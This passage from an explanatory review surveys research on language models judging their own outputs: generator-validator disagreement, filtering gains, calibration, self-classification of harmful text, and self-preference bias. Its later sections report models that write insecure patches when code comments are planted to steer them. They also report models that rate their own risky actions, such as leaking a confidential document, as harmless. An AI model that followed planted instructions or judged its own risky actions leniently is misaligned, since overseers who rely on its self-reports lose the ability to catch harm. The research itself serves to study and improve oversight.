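| W | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

The correction works here because the speaker's habits are nearly the same in both roles, so $r$ is close to 1 for all three answers. If the speaker instead picked R only 1% of the time when asked for a wrong answer, R's ratio would rise to 28.3 and C's would fall to 18.3, so R would wrongly rank above C. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that $r$ is about 1 but acknowledge that this is hard to check, because nobody can observe the averages behind it. They also note that language models are not coherent speakers, and that post-training focuses little on how models respond to requests for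 wrong answers.

### Training with the correction

Taking logarithms and setting $r$ to 1 gives a corrected generator score:

$$s(y) = \log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y)$$

Like the implicit reward in DPO, this score compares two probabilities, so a rare answer can outscore a common one. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate $p_{G'}$ by prompting the model for an incorrect answer. A version that takes less compute uses the probability of the answer text without any question. Holtzman and colleagues similarly divided by an option's probability after a generic phrase.

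The correction can help without any training. For Gemma-2-9b-it on instruction following, the lower-compute version raised the chance that a random correct response outscored a random incorrect one from 57.5% to 81.0%. Some of the apparent disagreement between generator and validator therefore came from using the raw probability as the score. The correction did not always improve the correlation between the two. On coding with Gemma-4-31b-it, the lower-compute version reduced it from 34.1 to 22.4, while the version that prompts for wrong answers raised it to 38.5.

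FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment) builds the corrected score into training. It takes two responses to the same prompt that the validator scores clearly differently, and calls the higher-scoring one $y^+$ and the other $y^-$. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$$

so the generator learns to follow the validator, the reverse of RankAlign's main version. Comparing only responses to the same prompt also avoids ranking a correct answer to one question below a correct answer to another because its wording is rarer.

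FLORA uses correctness labels for some responses as well as the model's own judgments. Two further terms in the loss use these labels to train the generator to produce the correct responses and the validator to give the right verdicts. FLORA also drops any pair in which $y^+$ is labelled wrong or $y^-$ is labelled correct, so a mistaken verdict on a labelled response does not become a training signal. Any gain from FLORA therefore has to be compared with the gain from training on the labels alone.

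Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA on IFEval (prompts with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length), HumanEval (programming exercises), and a task of naming members of categories. In the coding data, they wrote the variable names of all correct solutions in capitals, which made the solutions unusual but still correct. The table shows how often, in percent, the corrected generator score ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one. "Labels only" is ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled examples, and the FLORA column shows the better of FLORA's two versions in each row.

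| Task and model | Untrained | Labels only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9b-it | 78.2 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 85.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Coding, Gemma-4-31b-it | 72.9 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| Coding, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9b-it | 81.2 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

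FLORA came first in four of the six settings and tied with RankAlign in one. On coding with Qwen, training on the labels alone did better than either method. These results somewhat overstate FLORA's performance because they report its better version, whereas a developer would have to choose a version in advance. For Gemma on instructions, the version that prompts for wrong answers scored 60.8, well below the untrained model. That test used only 20 prompts.

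Correlation with the validator improved more. FLORA raised it from 35.5 to 62.8 for Gemma on instructions, where no other training method beat the untrained model. On coding with Gemma-4-31b-it, FLORA reached 76.3, compared with 49.0 for the next best method. On categories, RankAlign did slightly better than FLORA for both models.

The frequency correction seems to be useful in training. Training without it lowered the ranking score from 94.2 to 87.9 on coding with Gemma and from 85.1 to 78.5 on instructions, even though the final scoring still included it.

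The validators mostly kept or improved their accuracy, so FLORA did not reach agreement by making them worse. On coding, the Gemma validator's accuracy rose from 71.4% to as much as 88.3%. The labels probably account for part of that improvement, since training on them alone raised accuracy to 79.6%. On categories, accuracy fell slightly for both models.

These results all concern ranking fixed sets of responses, most of which other models wrote. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that FLORA improves a model's most likely answer.

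### Contradictions that remain

Frequency can explain why a model rarely generates an answer it judges correct, but not why it would often generate one it confidently judges incorrect. For the coherent speaker, $p_G$ can never exceed $p_V$, so if the validator gives an answer a 1% chance of being correct, the generator should produce it at most 1% of the time. By this standard, ChatGPT's rejection of 7+8=15 is a real contradiction if the model nearly always answers 15, because the validator should then give 15 a probability close to 1 of being correct.

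A single rejected answer is weaker evidence. The speaker in the example says W 5% of the time and would reject it each time, without any inconsistency. When there are many possible answers, a coherent speaker may reject almost everything it says. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Someone who has no idea of the date and has to guess gives each day a chance of about 0.3%, so they should say that whichever day they named is almost certainly wrong.

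But the prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew it. A coherent speaker this unsure would have admitted it, so giving a date and then confidently rejecting it would be a contradiction after all. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess in such cases partly because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that learns to guess for this reason may still validate answers reliably, and its rejections would then be useful warnings.

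A yes-or-no verdict can also make a reasonable guess look like a contradiction. If a question has one right answer and the model gives three candidates probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the first is its best guess, but it should still answer "No" when asked whether that guess is correct, because it gives the guess a 60% chance of being wrong. The olive example is ambiguous because "fruit" could be the most likely next word with a probability well below 50%. Checking whether $p_G$ exceeds $p_V$ requires the probabilities themselves.

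Those probabilities must come from ordinary sampling. Always giving the most likely answer is a sensible way to guess, but it would make the model look overconfident because it would give the 40% candidate every time. The comparison is also of little use for long answers. Any particular poem or program has a tiny probability, so $p_G$ will be below $p_V$ even if the validator is almost certain the answer is bad.

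When a question has only one correct answer, and only one way to write it, frequency cannot justify a disagreement between generation and validation. Every set $S$ then contains a single answer, so $p_G$ must equal $p_V$, and the validator's probabilities for all the candidates must add up to 1. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on a changed fact met neither condition, since they gave only the new answer but accepted the old one as well. The new training sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong.

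Davidson and colleagues found a milder form of this when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a certain position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs from one week before or after.

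## When a model's judgment can improve its own answers

A validator that approves every answer never disagrees with its generator, but it is useless as a source of reward. Every answer earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide training toward any answer over another. A model can learn from its own judgments only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and two validators each judge 100 of its answers. Validator A accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, while validator B accepts 70% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

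| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Accuracy among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 26 | 54/74 = 73% |
| B | 42 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 26 | 42/74 = 57% |

Validators A and B each reject 26 answers, so their rates of disagreement are the same. But keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 13 percentage points with A and lowers it by 3 with B. Li and colleagues' randomised score would be 70% for A and 45% for B if the validators judged mistakes made on request the same way as accidental ones.

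Let $p$ be the generator's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the validator accepts, and $e$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{accuracy among accepted answers} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)e}$$

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/e$. With A, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.7 to 1. Filtering therefore helps whenever $t$ is larger than $e$, even if the validator is very lenient. In the data from Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma accepted most of its wrong trivia answers, but keeping only the answers it accepted would still raise accuracy from 75.5% to about 82%.

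### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more general version of this calculation. Let $f$ be the generator and $J(f)$ the average quality of its answers, which is simply its accuracy when each answer is either right or wrong. A verifier $g$ gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns that score into a weight. Multiplying the generator's probabilities by the weights, and rescaling them to add up to 1 for each prompt, produces a new distribution, $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

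$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Giving accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0 is the filtering described above. Giving each answer a weight of $e^{\hat u_g/\beta}$ produces RLHF's target distribution when the verifier's score is the reward. When a model judges its own answers, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

The condition for a positive gap follows from a short calculation. For a single prompt, let $u$ be an answer's true quality, and take all averages over the generator's own answers. The average quality after reweighting is $\mathbb{E}[wu]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, so

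$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wu]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

For a given prompt, the gap is positive exactly when the weights correlate positively with quality among the generator's own answers. If this holds for every prompt, the overall gap is positive too.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the formula becomes

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(t-e)}{pt+(1-p)e}$$

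For A this gives 0.24 × 0.4 / 0.74, or 0.13. The gap is zero if the validator accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, for example by accepting everything. It is also zero if the generator's answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, because filtering then can't change the share that are right.

A developer who knows about a negative correlation can still use it. Song and colleagues point out that a small set of labelled answers is enough to detect it and reverse the weights. B rejects 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so keeping only the answers it rejects would give an accuracy of 69%.

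Because the definition reweights answers within each prompt, discarding hard questions does not count as an improvement. Suppose a model always answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, and its validator catches every error. Accuracy among the accepted answers rises from 50% to 100%, but the model still has no better answer to the question it gets wrong. A filtered training set can therefore have far fewer errors than the original without containing anything that would improve the model's answers.

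A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible there:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f[w(\hat u_g)]}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f}[u(x,y)]}{U_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f}[u(x,y)]}\right]$$

Here $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality. For a prompt with the example's numbers, A achieves 13 of a possible 40 points, a relative gap of 32%.

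### Measurements on base models

Song and colleagues measured these gaps in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, because some later training already includes self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged them in three ways: by the probability of the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect" (multiple choice), by a short justification followed by a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, and by a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

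The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The multiple-choice column shows the result of keeping the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question, and the other two show the result of keeping answers with a written score of at least 8. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score |
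|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

Multiple-choice judgments produced the largest gains but also the largest losses. Written scores were more dependable but added only about two points for most models. The relative gap grew with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues suggest that, with a suitable query, this gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and neither did the relative gap for some chat models.

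They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Multiple-choice filtering raised Qwen-2 0.5B's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 points and Llama-2 7B's by 2.2. But with written judgments, all three models gained less than one point.

Different queries to the same model often gave different verdicts, and combining the verdicts sometimes helped. For Qwen-2 1.5B, multiple choice alone added 5.3 points and written scores alone added 2.8, while keeping only answers that passed both checks added 7.7.

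Filtering did little to improve answers to factual questions. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, no model gained as much as one point, and a few lost about two. Song and colleagues attribute this to a model needing the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it. However, they tried only multiple-choice judgments on these questions.

On 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only some of the largest models gained much. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% and Llama-3.1 70B's from 1.7% to 7.2%, but slightly lowered Llama-3 70B's. It is surprising that so few models gained much, because checking a completed grid requires only looking for repeated numbers. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues suggested that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking maths but few of them checking sudoku.

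### Why the gains run out

If filtering improves a model's answers, training the model on the filtered answers and repeating the process might improve them further. Whether it does depends on which mistakes the validator misses.

Suppose validator A accepts 90% of right answers and half of wrong ones. If its decisions are random and independent in each round, repeated filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 73%, then 83%, then 90%. If it makes the same decision about an answer every time, the first round still raises accuracy to 73%, but later rounds remove nothing and accuracy stays there.

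Real models seem to be somewhere between these extremes. Song and colleagues repeatedly filtered and retrained four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. With written yes-or-no verdicts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four models. With multiple-choice judgments, which were tested on the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap nearly closed after one round. Some of the first-round improvement came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models merely learning to write answers in the required format.

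The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues tracked this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Training raised pass@k for small $k$ but lowered it for large $k$. The models answered more reliably overall, but they no longer found some correct answers that they had occasionally found before.

In two further experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues found that the loss of variety disappeared when they filtered with the true answers but remained when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as a fixed judge. These results suggest that variety fell because even the stronger judge accepted some wrong answers, which training then made more common. Progress only stalled in these experiments, but longer training against a model's own verdicts can make performance collapse.

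### Is checking easier than producing?

Self-improvement relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Computer scientists have good reasons to believe this for some problems, such as sudoku, which becomes extremely hard to solve as the grid grows but remains quick to check. People can also recognise a name they could not recall, or good writing they could not produce. Davidson and colleagues call these the computational, factual and aesthetic forms of the gap between checking and producing, and argue that researchers should not expect them all to behave alike.

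West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that language models can often produce work that they do not understand. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets for tasks such as dialogue, summarising and everyday reasoning. Crowd workers judged whether answers from the models and from people were acceptable. The models and people also tried to pick the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the correct one, and on 7 this was true of both models.

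On XSUM, a news summarisation dataset, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were clearly off-topic, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they contained subtle errors. People remained consistently accurate even then. The models also made frequent mistakes on questions about passages they had just written.

These results do not show that a model's judgments are worse than its answers, because West and colleagues compared models with people, not each model's ability to judge answers with its ability to generate them. The two scores also measure different things, since any acceptable answer counted as correct in generation but only the reference answer did in selection. The options in the selection task were not the model's own attempts, so a model could do badly on that task and still have a positive generation-verification gap.

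Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, made the more relevant comparison. They had a model write several answers to each question and pick the best one, then compared the average score of the picked answers with that of answers drawn at random from the same sets. The difference is a generation-verification gap for a validator that gives all the weight to one answer.

The study covered 14 models on maths, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following. Having a model choose among its own answers lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points in maths and 1.0 in trivia, and made almost no difference to truthfulness or instruction following. LLaMA-2 7B had the worst result, with its trivia accuracy falling from 37.1% to 20.2%. The only statistically significant gains were also in trivia, where LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. These gains are evidence against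 the idea that checking never helps with facts.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their answers than at producing them, but the lack of a significant gain in their tests does not rule out a small one. Most of the gains from written scores in Song and colleagues' tests were only two or three points, which a test with one choice for each of about 1,300 maths problems can easily miss. On those problems, LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points in Jiang and colleagues' test, which was not significant, and 3.4 in Song and colleagues'. The studies do conflict for LLaMA-3 8B, which lost 3.6 points in one and gained 2.1 in the other.

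The plausibility of the wrong answers mattered here too. When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, choosing raised accuracy by a large margin. The models could use a validator query well but had trouble with their own mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed Gemma wrong answers. Gemma replaced 99% of the answers unrelated to the question, but only 75% of the most plausible ones.

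Jiang and colleagues suspected that learning to predict the next word helps a model produce answers more than it helps the model judge them. Two Flan models, whose pretraining involved filling in missing parts of a text, gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and truthfulness. These models were also trained on different data from the others, so the gains may not come from the pretraining method.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

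Davidson and colleagues looked for a factual gap by controlling what models were trained on. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They then trained two sizes of model from each of four families on those sentences and tested them throughout training. The training data contained none of the test questions.

Every model learned to check the invented facts before it learned to state them. With more training, most models became as good at stating the facts as at checking them, but the smaller Phi-4 model never fully did. The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

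Current models show a similar difference on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, a model checking each claim separately at these rates would accept only the correct claim 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong claim 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither.

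By the filtering formula, these rates would raise accuracy among accepted scores from 50% to 87%. But that assumes the model rejects its own mistakes as readily as it rejected the wrong scores that the researchers made by randomly changing correct ones. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether choosing among a model's own samples improves its answers. Some of the apparent gain would come from rejecting every guess about games the model knows nothing about.

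In their headline comparison, which covered share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT-5.4 stated 45% of the facts correctly and scored 73% at checking them. The 28-point difference is not the improvement a developer could expect from filtering, because guessing would score 50% at checking but almost nothing at stating. Letting the model reason for longer did not help much. It accepted more correct claims (90% instead of 82%) but also more wrong ones (39% instead of 36%), so the ratio $t/e$ stayed at about 2.3.

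Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on factual questions because the models had already seen those facts often enough to state and check them. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Qwen-2 models answered only 7% to 41% of the questions correctly. The choice of wrong answers probably matters more, because a model may recognise that a randomly altered fact is wrong but accept an error it would make itself.

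### Newer models

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct check of whether the older results still hold. They tested 37 models, including reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, on nine benchmarks. Their main measure, "verifier gain", is the accuracy among accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. To see whether it predicts real improvements, they had 12 models answer each question up to ten times, stopping when a validator accepted an answer. The predictions became more accurate as the number of attempts increased.

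The results matched Song and colleagues' distinction between kinds of task. Checking helped most with maths, sudoku and logic puzzles, and least with questions that depend on knowledge. But the tendency for stronger models to gain more did not extend to reasoning models checking their own answers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing, although older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models still showed some gains.

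One reason may be that reasoning models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older families. A separate validator query then mostly repeats a check the model has already made. The remaining mistakes are also the ones a second check is most likely to miss. In the Qwen families, training to reason made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at judging other families' answers.

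More generally, validators accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Judges from a different family produced the largest gains, so a developer who only wants better answers may want to use another model as the judge. *Verification Mirage* supports this, since it found that models' bias towards their own errors remained after accounting for differences in how lenient validators were and how hard each model's mistakes were to spot.

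The judge need not be much better at solving problems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller models came within about 10% of the best models' accuracy at checking proofs, though their verdicts varied more between runs. Combining several specialised prompts let Qwen3.5-35B match Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can also train models to judge solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and could also judge another model's solutions.

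Self-checking may be more useful when a model can test its work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models that complete tasks by running commands on a computer. They recreated the computer's state at the point when each model first had a complete solution and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. They then compared the results with the model's own checks, which could include running programs and inspecting files.

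The models' checks passed 90% of the correct solutions and caught 61% of the incorrect ones. These averages imply that about 31% of the first solutions were correct, compared with 52% of those that passed. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, and the models repaired about half of the errors they caught.

Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the end of the task. Part of this rise probably came from ordinary further work, since a model that has a complete solution may not have finished the task. The checks also gave the models new information, such as error messages from failed programs, that they could not have got by rereading their own answers.

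## Using a model to classify its own outputs

A model's verdicts on its own outputs can be useful without any further training. In the simplest arrangement, the model labels each output once, for example as harmful or harmless, correct or incorrect, and a developer uses the label to decide whether to keep the output. When failures are rare, the number that get through is a much better measure of this filter than the average gain in quality.

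Suppose a model caught 90% of harmful text in tests on text from many sources, and it now classifies its own outputs, 100 of which are harmful. At the tested rate, it would miss 10 of them. But the misjudgment that led the model to write a harmful text may also lead it to classify that text as harmless. If it catches only 60% of its harmful outputs as a result, it would miss 40.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 60% |
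|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 198 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90/288 = 31% | 60/258 = 23% |
| Share of unflagged outputs that are harmful | 0.10% | 0.41% |

Most flags are wrong in both cases because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 98% of the flags would be right at 90% recall.

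The drop in recall is also hard to detect from the number of flags, which only falls from 288 to 258 even though four times as many harmful outputs get through. To notice the problem, someone would have to read outputs that the model passed, and even at the lower recall only about one in 244 of those is harmful.

### Thresholds and calibration

If the model gives a probability $p$ that an output is harmful, the developer has to choose the threshold above which to flag it. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm, which means

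$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a harmful output is 19 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging an output is a 5% probability of harm. This rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 5% of the outputs given a 5% probability are harmful. If they aren't calibrated, a developer can still label a sample of outputs and pick the threshold with the best error rates. But no threshold will work well unless harmful outputs tend to get higher probabilities than harmless ones.

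Most tests of calibration concern correctness. Kadavath and colleagues got encouraging results with P(True) in 2022, but *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports much worse ones for newer models on scientific questions with long answers. Many models gave scores close to 1 and rarely used intermediate values, and the scores did not correlate meaningfully with correctness. The models put nearly all their probability on a single token, so P(True) carried little information about their uncertainty.

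A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 private questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Several models had reasonable accuracy but did worse than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random, while two did better than the human tester. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

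When a model is overconfident, a confidence threshold can let through many more wrong answers than its value suggests. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a "decision model" from the vendor TypeSafe, on medical questions. GPT-6 Sol's average probability for its chosen option exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points, and Jev's by 5.8 to 13.6. When GPT-6 Sol used medium reasoning, only 41.1% of the answers it gave a probability of 80% to 90% were correct.

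The gap was even wider in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant estimate of 10.3% would have scored 0.093.

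The model made these forecasts before any attempt, so they were not judgments of finished answers, and choosing problems by their estimates favours those with estimates that are too high. Still, the model more often than not gave higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve. A developer could have used the probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but could not have relied on them being accurate.

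### Error rates on the model's own outputs

The drop in recall from 90% to 60% in the example is hypothetical but realistic in size. It multiplies the odds of a miss by six, from 1:9 to 2:3. *Verification Mirage* reports factors of 2.3 to 8.5 for models judging their own errors, which would lower a recall of 90% to between 80% and 51%.

The six models in that study were small, and they checked answers about images rather than detecting harmful text. They were also poor classifiers to begin with, accepting on average 71.0% of their own wrong answers and giving wrong verdicts about half the time.

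An output's position in the conversation also affects how a model rates it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and other actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline format, the patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the other formats, the model rated a patch from its own previous turn, or wrote and rated one in a single response.

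For code, the score was how often a random working patch got a higher rating than a random failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and 0.89 when the patch and rating were in a single response. The ratings rose most for failing patches, the ones a filter needs to catch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the score stayed at 0.99 in the previous-turn and single-response formats. A developer who tested the classifier only on another model's patches would therefore have missed the problem.

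There is less evidence about harmfulness. The harmful-questions task from Li and colleagues produced a score for only one model. Khullar and colleagues tested harm by planting comments in code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that it had written the patch. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

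Measuring recall on a model's own outputs takes a lot of labelling when failures are rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, finding 100 harmful examples means labelling about 10,000 outputs, and a recall of 60% measured on those 100 would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. General test sets are therefore attractive, but they may not contain the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

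### Recognising and preferring its own text

One explanation for lenient self-review is that models recognise their own writing and prefer it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by two other models and by people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 articles. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

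Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of these summaries, so some of the preference could have been deserved. It can't all have been deserved, because when two models compared their summaries with each other's, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. The preferences were also unstable. Swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

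Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, knowledge and coding tasks with checkable answers to separate cases where a model rightly prefers its own answer from cases where it wrongly does. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. In maths pairs with exactly one right answer, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. A strong model makes few mistakes, so its verdicts can look reliable overall even if it fails to recognise most of its own mistakes.

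That 86% could reflect the judge's bias toward its own text or its inability to judge questions it can't solve. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the replacement just as much, authorship can't be the reason. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

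Models differed in whether they favoured their own outputs. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average preference of 54.1%, 20.0 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9%, 4.7 points less than it gave other models'. On one of the news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 gave its own summaries a preference 17.8 points lower than it gave others.

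This seems to conflict with the large effect that *Verification Mirage* reports for a model's own errors, but the two results may be compatible. A model that treats a wrong answer as correct will tend to accept it from any source, but that answer is most likely to appear among the model's own outputs. Consistent with this, Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. An error gets through a filter whether the model favors its own outputs or is wrong about the answer, but hiding the author won't fix the second problem.

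Newer models don't always favour their own text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text, nine favoured the other text and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own text most strongly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly favoured the other text. *M-GATE* (2026) found little self-preference in translation tests after accounting for quality, and the effect was negligible or not statistically significant for the Anthropic and OpenAI judges. But its method compares three judges with one another, so it can't detect a bias that all three share.

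Researchers have also suggested that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which would include their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that the judge models found similarly predictable. Among the most predictable outputs, self-preference persisted on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 where 1 would mean no bias, but nearly disappeared on health questions, at 1.03. Predictability therefore can't fully explain the preference on coding tasks.

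### Fresh contexts, reasoning and other judges

A developer can try to avoid these problems by moving the review to a new conversation, which worked well for GPT-5's patches. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The benefit comes from removing the output from the model's own turn.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found less benefit in a small study of code, documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items, each with five planted errors. It found 27.1% of the errors when reviewing in a new session and 28.3% in a single review in the original session. The new-session review had somewhat fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing in a new session did clearly better than a second review in the original session. Because the errors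 were planted, the study doesn't show whether a new session helps a model notice its own mistakes.

The models in *Verification Mirage* accepted most of the wrong answers even though they judged them in a new context, without being told who had written them. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much either, because the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. It worked better to have the model identify a visible detail that would separate its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. In a first test, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

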